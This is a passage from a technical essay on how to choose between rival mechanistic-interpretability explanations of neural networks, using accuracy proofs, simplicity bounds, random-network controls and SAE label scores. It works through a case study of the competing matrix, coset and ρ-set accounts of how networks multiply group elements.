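| Compare the score of each number with the next | 99 comparisons | 14.4% |
| The same, plus 57 with 59 and 58 with 60 | 101 comparisons | 99.96% |

The first proof doesn't rely on an explanation of the network and gives the exact accuracy, but it would be infeasible for a network with longer inputs. The second uses the explanation and is a million times shorter. However, because 59 doesn't outscore 58, the researcher can no longer infer that every number above 58 outscores every number up to 58. She can guarantee a correct answer only for inputs whose four numbers are all 58 or lower or all 59 or higher. The two extra comparisons show that the problem is limited to 58 and 59, so the network fails only when 59 is the largest number and 58 is also present, which happens in 40,370 of the 100 million inputs.

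A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the verifier checks each step against the weights. If the researcher had assumed that smaller numbers get higher scores, nearly all her comparisons would have failed and she would have proved almost nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that in the work of Gross and colleagues, more faithful explanations led to tighter guarantees and shorter proofs. Proof length is therefore a better test than the number of gates, because an explanation must be right about the weights to shorten the proof.

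The method still leaves some candidates tied. The guarantee covers the network's accuracy, so the proof needs only those details of the mechanism that bear on accuracy. In the example, the researcher never had to say how the network computes its scores, and two accounts of that step would do equally well. For XOR, running the network on all four inputs is already a very short proof, so neither formula can shorten it much. (A later section describes how researchers used such proofs on networks that multiply group elements.)

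A true explanation can also lead to a poor guarantee, because a proof must cover the worst combination of noise from unused mechanisms, even if that combination almost never occurs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models with more of this noise.

### Whether training favours simple mechanisms

So far, simplicity looks mostly like a convenience. It would be evidence that an explanation is true if training tended to produce simple mechanisms, and there is good evidence for something close to this.

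Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. Such a network can receive 128 different inputs, so its whole behaviour fits in a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible strings. They measured the complexity of a string by how well a standard compression method could shorten it. They then set the weights of a network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, roughly in line with an earlier bound for such networks:

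$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f) + b}$$

Here $K(f)$ is the estimated complexity of the function, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) gives part of the reason. The procedure that turns a list of weights into a function is short to describe, and short procedures tend to produce simple outputs more often than complex ones.

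Mingard and colleagues also tested whether this bias helps networks learn. In some networks, drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakens the bias. The researchers trained some networks with a strong bias and some with a weak one on 64 of the 128 inputs, then tested them on the rest. The networks with the strong bias made far fewer mistakes when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picks at random among all the functions that fit the training data would do no better than chance on the other inputs.

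Researchers now widely accept that neural networks are biased towards simple functions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) describes this bias as an important principle, but says researchers still have to work out how training produces it.

However, the evidence is about functions, and a function here is just a list of outputs. The OR formula and the difference formula both output 0, 1, 1, 0, so they are equally complex by this measure. A bias towards simple functions can explain why a network learned XOR instead of something more complicated, but it gives no reason to prefer either formula. The tens of thousands of explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for one network all describe this same simple function.

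A simple function can also have a complicated implementation. A programmer can write modular addition in one line, but the networks in the previous section place the numbers on several circles and combine the results. Someone who expected these networks to implement the shortest program would have been wrong.

The argument might still extend to mechanisms. If one way of computing XOR works for a wide range of weights and another needs precise values, random weights will produce the first more often, and training may too. The simpler mechanism would then be the one that constrains the weights least, which may not be the one with the fewest gates or the shortest description in English. Which mechanism is simpler would also depend on the architecture, as it did for the clock and pizza algorithms. To use this argument, a researcher would have to measure how often training produces each mechanism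 in networks like the one she is studying.

### Guarding against lucky fits

Another reason to prefer short explanations doesn't depend on how training works. The more explanations a researcher is willing to consider, the more likely it is that a false one passes her tests by luck.

Learning theory makes this exact, with a bound that Mingard and colleagues apply to networks and that works for explanations too. Suppose a false explanation mispredicts a share $\varepsilon$ of interventions. The probability that it passes $m$ randomly chosen tests is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. If the researcher could have proposed any of $N$ explanations, the probability that at least one this bad passes everything is at most $N e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

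$$\varepsilon \leq \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every explanation that passes all the tests has an error rate no higher than this. There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ explanations of at most $n$ bits, so limiting their length also limits $N$. The table uses 95% confidence.

| Longest explanation considered | Tests passed | Error rate at most |
|---|---|---|
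| 40 bits | 1,000 | 3.1% |
| 43 bits | 1,000 | 3.3% |
| 400 bits | 1,000 | 28% |
| 400 bits | 10,000 | 2.8% |

This is a good reason to distrust an explanation with hundreds of adjustable details that has passed only a few tests. It also suggests an answer to Méloux and colleagues' question about one extra node. If the node adds three bits to the explanation's length, it raises the limit by about 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to justify dismissing a candidate. A long explanation can also make up for its length by passing more tests.

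The bound holds in any language, but only if the researcher chose the language before she saw the results. If she afterwards picks a language that makes her favourite explanation short, she has in effect considered many more explanations than she counted. The bound also covers only further interventions of the kind she tested. Two explanations that pass every such test can have the same low error rate and still describe different mechanisms.

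### Simple accounts and new inputs

A short explanation can fit the tested inputs but fail on others because it leaves out something that matters only there. Friedman and colleagues found in 2023 that simplified models of a network can fail on new data in this way. For example, a researcher might sort a network's inputs into clusters and assume that the network treats every input in a cluster alike. Using fewer clusters makes this explanation simpler. The explanation may work well for typical inputs but badly for one that is unlike the rest of its cluster.

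The bilinear network from the section on weights, for example, computes $(a - b)^2$, which equals XOR when both inputs are 0 or 1. A researcher could describe it with the rule "1 if the inputs differ, otherwise 0" and be right about all four of those inputs. On the input (0, 2), however, her rule gives 1 and the network gives 4. The rule describes what the network was trained to do, and it seemed accurate only because she hadn't tested other numbers.

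Bushnaq and colleagues accept that a description that omits a network's mostly inactive circuits isn't completely faithful, but they think the loss is usually worth it because the description is much shorter and still predicts almost every case anyone cares about. This is reasonable for someone who wants a usable summary. A researcher who wants to know which of two mechanisms a network runs should first compare the simplified account with the longer one on held-out inputs and interventions, including unusual ones. If only the shorter account fails, the researcher shouldn't keep it just because it is shorter.

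## Separating what is true from what people find easy to read

A short explanation can still be hard to read. "The output is 1 when direction 4,071 exceeds direction 212" is short, but it means little to someone who doesn't know what the two directions represent. An explanation is legible if people can name its parts and follow its steps. Researchers rarely list legibility as a criterion, but it affects which explanations they find and which they keep.

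### Where legibility enters

The preference for explanations that are easy to read first affects what researchers look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns single directions, so it may split up a variable that the network represents across several. The fragments with obvious names are then more likely to end up in a published explanation.

Readability affects which algorithms researchers test. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can score only algorithms that someone has proposed, and people propose algorithms they can understand. The two XOR formulas that Méloux and colleagues tested both consist of familiar logic gates. A network's real intermediate values might not correspond to any gate or word.

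The choice of examples can also mislead researchers, who often decide what a neuron does by reading the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that a neuron in the language model BERT could seem to represent one concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. They attributed this partly to the narrow range of sentences in each collection. For example, a neuron's top texts might all be about football in a sports archive and elections in a news archive. The neuron might respond to contests in general, or to something that has no name.

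### How an automatic score is computed

An SAE can have over 100,000 features, so researchers usually have a language model label them. The model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a short description. A judge, also a language model, then uses the description to predict when the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three versions of this test:

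- Simulation: the judge predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- Detection: the judge picks out the texts that contain a token on which the feature is active.
- Fuzzing: each text has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones on which the feature is active.

For fuzzing, they report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the judge gives a correctly marked text a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one:

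$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{correct}} > s_{\text{incorrect}})$$

Suppose the judge rates four correctly marked texts 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and four incorrectly marked ones 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Of the 16 possible pairs of one correctly marked and one incorrectly marked text, the correctly marked text has the higher rating in 15, so the score is 15/16, or about 0.94. Guessing would give about 0.5.

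This procedure never checks what the network does with the feature, so a feature that affects nothing can score 1.0 if a short phrase predicts when it is active. A feature the network relies on can score badly because it takes a page to describe.

### Readable features in random networks

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In some copies, they kept the original embeddings, the vectors that represent each token as it enters the network. As a control, they ran the trained models but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token occurred.

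In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones, while the control stayed near 0.5. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. For two randomly chosen features per layer in the largest model, scores over the first five sampled layers average 0.92 for the trained network, 0.83 for the random network with its original embeddings, and 0.51 for the control. Ten features per network are too few for a reliable comparison, but individual cases are informative.

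| Network and layer | What the feature is active on | Automatic description | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 4 | "black" | The colour black | 0.993 |
| Trained, 0 | "Kre" in names such as Kreiger | Words starting with "Re", often indicating repetition | 0.961 |
| Trained, 28 | Part of "Procter", in Procter & Gamble | Short fragments of words | 0.713 |
| Random, 16 | "record" | The word "record", as a document or achievement | 0.969 |
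| Random, 12 | "hand", often in "on the other hand" | Body parts or objects held in the hand | 0.917 |
| Control, 0 | No visible pattern | A suffix or word, often an article or preposition | 0.503 |

The second and fifth descriptions are wrong or misleading, but they score far higher than the vague description of the "Procter" feature. A rough hint is presumably enough for the judge to tell the right tokens from arbitrary ones. A high score therefore doesn't show that a description is accurate.

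Random networks may have readable features because their input is already structured. If an activation is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of a few active features and $D$ holds their directions, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The features' directions change from layer to layer, but the same few features stay active. The word "record" enters the network as the same vector each time, so an SAE can still find a direction for it several layers later. This explanation leaves out attention and the nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random MLPs also make their input sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

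Another measure did separate the networks. For each feature, they calculated the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token $t$. Entropy is 0 for a feature that is active on only one token. In trained networks it rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and high label scores. In random networks, the well-described features were mostly active on one or a few tokens. Entropy would be a poor way to choose between explanations, though, because a trained network may well use some single-token features.

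Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computation. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. The result may depend on the data, since an earlier study of chess-playing transformers found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

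Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the SAE instead. They first tested ordinary SAEs on synthetic activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK SAEs recovered only 43% of the features and the other three types only 7% to 9%.

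They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts held at or near random starting values. One version froze the decoder directions, another froze the encoder directions, and a third kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

| Score | Ordinary SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
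| Finding a known concept with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These SAEs are only partly random. One with fixed decoder directions can still learn *when* each feature should be active, which the label score measures. In the third version, a direction that starts at right angles to a true feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 to it. That is still below the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match, so an SAE can apparently score almost as well as a normal one without finding directions that would count as correct. Even the test of targeted edits did not distinguish these SAEs from normal ones. If two candidate explanations use different SAE features, good scores on these four measures are weak evidence that either set consists of the network's own variables.

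### What a random-network control can show

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs a similar check, in which researchers run the whole analysis on networks that can't contain the mechanism. If they analyse $B$ randomised networks, the probability of doing at least this well by chance is estimated as

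$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, $\hat{p}$ is 1/21, or 0.048, if none of them matches the trained network, and 0.095 if one does.

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT did better than chance at predicting whether a film review was positive, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable from those of the randomised copies.

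A third probe predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. The trained layers raised that figure slightly, and random layers in their place still left it at about 38%. A researcher who probed only a late layer could easily conclude that the network's layers had computed a map that was mostly present in the embeddings. Training put that information in the embeddings, so an explanation in which the later layers compute it from scratch would be wrong.

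The choice of random network therefore matters. Randomising all the weights tests whether training contributed anything, while randomising everything except the embeddings tests whether the later layers did. Some scores, such as how well a circuit preserves the network's predictions, are meaningless on a random network because its predictions are useless. In those cases, a researcher can randomise only one block of layers or use a partly trained checkpoint.

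An explanation can fail the control and still be true. The random network in the table, for example, does have a direction for "record". Passing the control also doesn't show which of two rival algorithms is right, because both may fit the trained network far better than they fit any random one.

### Patterns that people cannot recognise

A network can also use information that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues showed this for image classifiers in 2019. They altered photographs very slightly so that a trained classifier got them wrong, for example by classifying a dog as a cat. They then labelled each photograph with the wrong class the classifier had given it. To a person, these photographs look mislabelled. But a new classifier trained only on them did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The alterations must have contained patterns that also help to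 distinguish real cats from real dogs.

An explanation of such a classifier in terms of ears and whiskers could convince people yet omit much of what the classifier uses. A researcher can detect the omission by measuring the error of the best legible explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this the residual risk, the smallest average error that any explanation of the permitted kind can achieve. Suppose the best explanation in terms of nameable features mispredicts the results of 30% of interventions, and the best one that may use any direction mispredicts 5%. Then the restriction to nameable features has excluded something the network uses. If both mispredict 5%, the restriction has reduced accuracy little, if at all, although the legible explanation could still be the wrong one.

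### Why tidy explanations feel right

Méloux and colleagues suggest that people expect a single explanation partly for psychological reasons. People prefer accounts that combine separate observations into one story, and they want a definite conclusion, but incompatible explanations provide neither.

Lombrozo studied a related preference in four experiments published in 2007. Participants read about an alien with two symptoms. The alien could have one disease that caused both symptoms, or two diseases that each caused one. Without information about how common the diseases were, people favoured the single disease. With that information, they needed disproportionately strong evidence to favour two.

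This can lead to mistakes. Suppose the single disease affects 1 alien in 1,000, and the other two each affect 1 in 20, independently. The probability that an alien has both of the other two is 1/400, so the two-disease explanation is 2.5 times as likely. Lombrozo found that people who chose a simple but unlikely explanation also tended to overestimate how common its cause was. But people did choose two diseases when the probabilities clearly supported them.

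These judgments were about imaginary illnesses, so they are only indirect evidence about how researchers judge explanations of networks. But researchers can face a similar choice. If one attention head affects two behaviours, the explanation that it does the same job in both is like the single-disease explanation, and a researcher may accept it before checking how often heads do unrelated jobs.

The philosopher J. D. Trout has argued that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to truth. He traces it partly to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a result as predictable once we know it. A researcher who has just read a feature's top texts and its label is prone to this bias, because the label makes the texts look like obvious examples of it.

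### The case for legibility

Legibility still matters, because a correct explanation that nobody can follow may not help anyone audit or repair a model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, and accepts this as a reason to restrict the explanations under consideration.

Explanations that are easy to read are also easier to test. Someone who reads that a group of neurons holds "a or b" can work out what should happen if she copies the group's activations from a run on input (1, 1) into a run on input (0, 0). If the explanation consisted of unnamed directions, she could still run it to compute predictions, but it would be harder to think of an experiment that might refute it.

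The best argument that networks sometimes contain structure people can understand is that some legible explanations have passed tests they could easily have failed. In networks that do modular addition, researchers could usually replace neurons with simple waves and keep the accuracy. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that SAE features that recur across seeds get higher label scores, so legibility seems to be associated with reproducibility.

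Successful legible explanations show that networks contain some legible structure, which makes it reasonable to search for more. It is harder to say how much of a network is legible, because researchers publish the cases they managed to understand. When a legible and an illegible candidate have passed the same tests, these successes are only modest support for the legible one, much like the recurrence of a mechanism in other networks.

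### Choosing without the labels

A researcher can keep the benefits of legibility and still prevent it from deciding the question too early:

1. Replace the names in each candidate with codes, such as "feature 17" for "the Paris feature", and fix its predictions as numbers. Have someone who doesn't know the names score the candidates on interventions.
2. Write the labels afterwards, from one collection of text. Test them on another, including texts on which the feature is only weakly active.
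3. Run the same analysis on at least 20 randomised networks, including some that keep the original embeddings. Report the size of the difference as well as $\hat{p}$.
4. If the candidates use SAE features, repeat the analysis with an SAE that has random parts.
5. Measure how much accuracy the restriction to legible explanations costs.
6. If candidates are still tied, choose the most legible one if that suits the purpose, and say so.

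The last step could take a single sentence in a paper: "Explanations A and B predicted the results of all 400 interventions equally well, and we describe A because its steps are easier to follow." Readers would then know that B could still be correct, and someone could test it with a new experiment.

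## A worked case: rival accounts of networks that multiply group elements

In 2023 and 2024, three teams gave three different explanations of how small networks multiply the elements of a group. Their networks were nearly identical, and the teams could inspect every weight and run every possible input. The dispute is therefore a good test case for the constraints, although none of the teams applied them in the order used here.

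### The task

There are six ways to rearrange three objects. We can write each as three digits that say where the objects in positions 1, 2 and 3 go. For example, 231 moves the first object to position 2, the second to position 3 and the third to position 1. The product $xy$ is the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing $y$ and then $x$. If $x$ is 213 and $y$ is 321, then $xy$ is 312 but $yx$ is 231.

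These six permutations form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the same set. One element must leave the others unchanged when combined with them, each element must have an element that undoes it, and changing the brackets in a longer product must not change the result.

The network receives $x$ and $y$ and has to output $xy$. The researchers mostly used the permutations of five objects, a group called S5, which has 120 elements and therefore 14,400 possible inputs. With one hidden layer, the network's score for a possible answer $z$ is

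$$\text{score}(z) = w(z) + \sum_i u_i(z)\,\text{ReLU}\big[\,l_i(x) + r_i(y)\,\big]$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each neuron $i$ has three lists of numbers, $l_i$, $r_i$ and $u_i$, with one entry per group element. The three accounts are claims about what is in those lists.

### The matrix account

A representation assigns a matrix to every element of a group, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their product. For example, if three objects are placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation of them is a rotation or reflection, which a 2×2 matrix describes. A simpler representation, the sign, assigns 1 to permutations made from an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Both are irreducible, meaning they don't split into smaller representations.

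In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network looks up the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(xy)$, and scores each answer $z$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(xy)\rho(z^{-1})$. The element $z^{-1}$ undoes $z$, so when $z$ is the right answer, the two matrices cancel and the trace is as large as possible. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the procedure becomes the clock algorithm.

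Chughtai and colleagues' main network learned S5 using two representations, the sign representation and the four-dimensional standard representation. Their traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. The two representations also accounted for nearly all the variance in the input weights and 94% of that in the output weights. When the researchers removed the directions for the standard representation of $xy$ from the hidden layer, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than guessing. Removing the directions for $x$ and $y$ alone made no difference.

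The account was weakest on the multiplication. Only about 11% of the variance in the neurons for the standard representation came from the product, and another 12% fitted none of the expected terms. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that this 12% was a by-product of multiplying with a single ReLU, but they did not work out how the neurons multiply.

### The coset account

A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group. For example, the permutations 123 and 132, which leave the first object in place, form a subgroup. Multiplying both by 213 gives 213 and 231, the two permutations that move the first object to position 2. A shifted copy like this is called a coset. Multiplying on the other side gives a different kind of coset, whose permutations all move the same object to position 1.

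Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same setup and concluded that each neuron compares two cosets. Suppose a neuron checks whether $xy$ moves the first object to position 3. It needs to know where $y$ sends that object, and which position $x$ moves to position 3. If the two positions are the same, the answer is yes. The neuron can assign 1, 0 and −1 to the three positions and subtract the value for $y$ from the value for $x$:

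| | $x$ moves 1 to 3 | $x$ moves 2 to 3 | $x$ leaves 3 in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ leaves the first object in 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| $y$ moves it to 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $y$ moves it to 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 0 exactly when the product moves the first object to position 3. If the result is positive, the product doesn't move it there, so the neuron lowers the scores of answers that would, relative to the others. ReLU sets negative results to 0, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect those cases. With enough neurons for the other objects and positions, the right answer is the only one whose score no neuron lowers.

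Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the permutations of six objects. For each neuron's inputs, they searched all the subgroups for the one with the smallest value of

$$C_H(f) = \frac{\sum_{gH} \text{variance of } f \text{ within the coset } gH}{\text{variance of } f \text{ over the whole group}}$$

This score is 0 if the neuron treats all members of a coset alike. It was below 1 for more than 99.2% of neurons, and below a millionth for most of those. Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

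They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They also showed why the traces had fitted so well. If the network penalises answers that send objects to the wrong positions, it is in effect counting how many objects each answer sends to the right one. For the product 312, the two accounts give these scores:

| Possible answer | Trace | Objects sent to the right position |
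|---|---|---|
| 312 | 2 | 3 |
| 132, 213 or 321 | 0 | 1 |
| 123 or 231 | −1 | 0 |

The count is always the trace plus one, and adding one to every score doesn't change which answer scores highest. The same relation holds for the standard representation of S5. So the match between traces and output scores, which looked like strong evidence for the matrix account, couldn't distinguish it from the coset account.

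### The ρ-set account

The coset account doesn't say which values a neuron should assign to its cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a pattern in these values. The matrices of a representation $\rho$ can permute a finite set of vectors, which they call a ρ-set. For three objects, the arrows from the centre of the triangle to its corners are one. In their account, each neuron belongs to a pair of these vectors, $b$ and $b'$, and its three lists are, up to scaling,

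$$l(x) = b^\top \rho(x)\, a, \qquad r(y) = -a^\top \rho(y)\, b', \qquad u(z) = -b^\top \rho(z)\, b'$$

There is at least one neuron for every pair, and all of them share the direction $a$.

In the triangle, $l(x)$ measures how far one corner lies along $a$ after a rearrangement. If we choose $a$ so that the corners lie at 1, 0 and −1, we get the neuron in the coset table above. The ρ-set account also requires the other neurons to use the same three values, and it fixes the output weights. With nine such neurons, the right answer scores 2 on every input. For the inputs 213 and 321, the wrong answers 132 and 321 score 0.5 and the other three wrong answers score −1.

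The traces explain 80% of the variance in these scores, though the two are not identical. A network that followed the ρ-set account perfectly would therefore produce outputs much like those of a network that multiplies matrices.

Wu and colleagues also proved that a list of weights that uses a single representation and is constant on cosets must have the form of $l$ or $r$ above. The earlier teams had each observed half of this pattern. Their observations are compatible, but they inferred incompatible algorithms from them.

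### What the proofs guaranteed

Wu and colleagues turned the coset and ρ-set accounts into compact proofs of accuracy. The program for the ρ-set account works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the account exactly.
2. Compute the margin by which its right answer beats every wrong one. Because this margin is the same for every input, one run is enough.
3. Use the weights to calculate how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
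4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than that difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

They applied this to 100 networks trained on S5. Running every input took 2.20 seconds on average, while the ρ-set proof took 0.75 seconds. The ρ-set proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half, so almost no network had a guarantee near the mean of 50.4%. The coset proof guaranteed nothing for any of them.

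Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 did not fit the ρ-set account. In some, the direction $a$ differed between neurons, and in others some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The mean guarantee for the remaining 55 was 91.7%. That figure is somewhat inflated, because they found many of these 45 by investigating networks for which the proof had failed. The timings also leave out the time needed to find the ρ-sets.

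The coset proof's failure is weaker evidence than the ρ-set proof's success. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to translate the coset account into a proof themselves and may have made assumptions that were too pessimistic. The account leaves many values open, and a proof has to allow for the worst of them. The failure suggests that the coset account is incomplete, but the neurons may still use cosets.

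### Applying the constraints

| Constraint | What researchers did | Effect on the three accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | A second team repeated the first team's setup | Weakened the matrix account |
| New interventions | Four kinds on S5, then the same on a group without useful cosets | Removed none |
| Reuse across tasks | No test within one network | None |
| Weights | Fitted the weights and proved accuracy bounds | Favoured the ρ-set account in about half the networks |
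| Training history | Two teams each tracked their own measure | Removed none |
| Other networks | Many seeds and several groups | Limited the scope of the coset and ρ-set accounts |
| Simplicity | Compared dimensions, neuron counts and proofs | Favoured the ρ-set account where the proof worked |
| Legibility | No test | None |

The dispute arose when Stander and colleagues repeated the earlier work. They confirmed that the weights concentrate on a few representations, but could not find the lookup tables of matrices. We know less about how stable each team's own analysis is. Wu and colleagues say the step that groups vectors into ρ-sets is fragile, so they ran it several times per network and kept the version with the best guarantee. Choosing the best version can't produce a false guarantee, but they don't report how much the versions differed.

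Stander and colleagues swapped the two inputs' embeddings, reversed the signs of one or both, added noise, and replaced ReLU with the absolute value. All the results agreed with the coset account, and the researchers considered the last one hard to explain by matrix multiplication because the loss fell. This evidence became less convincing when Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, that group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing just the identity, so the coset account can't apply.

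| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with a mean of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with a mean of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The effects go in the same direction in both columns, and taking the absolute value lowered the loss in both. The interventions tested predictions of the coset account, but other algorithms lead to the same predictions.

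Two rival accounts can also both pass a test that replaces parts of the network with idealised versions. Chughtai and colleagues replaced neurons with the matrix entries their account predicts, and the loss fell by 70%. Wu and colleagues replaced all the weights with their own idealised ones, and the loss fell in every network that fitted their account.

A better experiment would start from a neuron for which the accounts make different predictions. In the three-object example, 123 and 213 both leave the third object in place. The coset account predicts that the neuron in the table won't respond when $x$ changes from one to the other, while the matrix account by itself allows it to respond. The coset measurements already suggest that it wouldn't. To distinguish the coset and ρ-set accounts, a researcher could check whether the right answer gets the same score on every input, which only the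 ρ-set account requires. Wu and colleagues report that trained networks come close to this.

Each network learned only one task, so nobody tested reuse within a single network. A researcher could add a second output that gives only where the product sends the first object. If the coset or ρ-set account is right, the network could compute this output from the neurons that handle that object, so ablating the others might leave it intact. If the network multiplies whole matrices, there is no obvious reason for different neurons to handle different objects. Like any test of reuse, this one would help only if the network did reuse those neurons.

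Evidence from the weights narrowed the choice most. If neurons only had to hold mixtures of matrix entries, many mixtures would work. Wu and colleagues found that each neuron's mixture reduces to the simple form $b^\top \rho(x)\,a$, and that its output weights follow from its input weights. Neither earlier account requires this structure. This structure also explains what the ReLU contributes, which the matrix account had left open.

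The training history didn't distinguish between the accounts. In the main network of Chughtai and colleagues, the sign representation appeared after about 250 passes through the data and the standard one after about 50,000. Stander and colleagues saw the typical neuron settle on cosets as the error on new inputs fell. A network that forms ρ-sets would show both changes. Tracking when the neurons come to share a direction would be more useful, but none of the three papers does this.

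Later theory hasn't settled the matter either. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) analyses how representations emerge during training, but in networks that use polynomials in place of ReLU and start from very small weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also uses irreducible representations, and covers finite groups in general. Both the matrix and ρ-set accounts predict that each neuron settles on one representation, so seeing this happen would not distinguish them.

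The matrix account has the widest scope, since Chughtai and colleagues found the same general pattern in seven groups and two architectures, but this is partly because it leaves the multiplication step unspecified. The ρ-set account is more specific and fails more often. It doesn't fit 45% of networks on S5, 48% on the permutations of four objects, and 78% on the even permutations of five. All the S5 networks that Wu and colleagues examined fit both earlier observations, about representations and about cosets. Some networks therefore have the features that all three teams describe but still lack a complete explanation.

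Which representations count as simple depends on the measure. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to learn representations with fewer dimensions more often. But over 50 seeds, networks learned the standard representation of S5 much more often than another that also has four dimensions, and some learned five-dimensional ones. The size of the smallest ρ-set fits these results better, because a complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set.

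| Representation of S5 | Dimensions | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons for a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| First five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Standard combined with sign | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 | 12 | 144 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 |

Wu and colleagues say this order matches how often networks learn each representation. The match is clearest at the two ends, since Chughtai and colleagues describe the middle three as about equally common and never saw the last. Their main network had only 128 neurons, too few for a complete circuit for either representation in the last two rows. If a network of that size learns the second five-dimensional representation, the ρ-set account doesn't fully cover how it does so.

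None of the teams tested whether their choices were influenced by how easy an account was to understand. They may have been, since the matrix account extends an algorithm already known from modular addition, and the meaning of each coset neuron can be stated in a sentence. A test could give analysts the weights of networks built to use one mechanism or the other, without telling them which. If analysts reported the same mechanism for both kinds of network, their confidence in the real case would be weaker evidence.

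Later authors disagree on how the dispute ended. McCracken and colleagues write that the coset work refuted the claim that all these networks use the matrix algorithm, and propose approximate cosets as the common element. *Sequential Group Composition* says that Wu and colleagues unified the two formalisms. Wu and colleagues themselves call their explanation a step towards unifying them, which is fairer because it covers about half the networks.

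### What carries over to large models

In this dispute, good fits to the output, ablations that hurt performance and successful interventions all supported accounts that later turned out to be incomplete. Researchers commonly accept the same kinds of evidence for explanations of language models. Stander and colleagues note that they had every possible input, a small network and a well-understood task with mathematical tools made for it. Researchers who study language models have none of these advantages, so this evidence should persuade them less.

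The way this dispute narrowed is harder to reproduce elsewhere. Group theory allowed Wu and colleagues to state all three accounts in the same terms and prove how they relate. The symmetry of the task also let them check an idealised network using a single input. We have no comparable theory of which inputs a language model should treat as equivalent.

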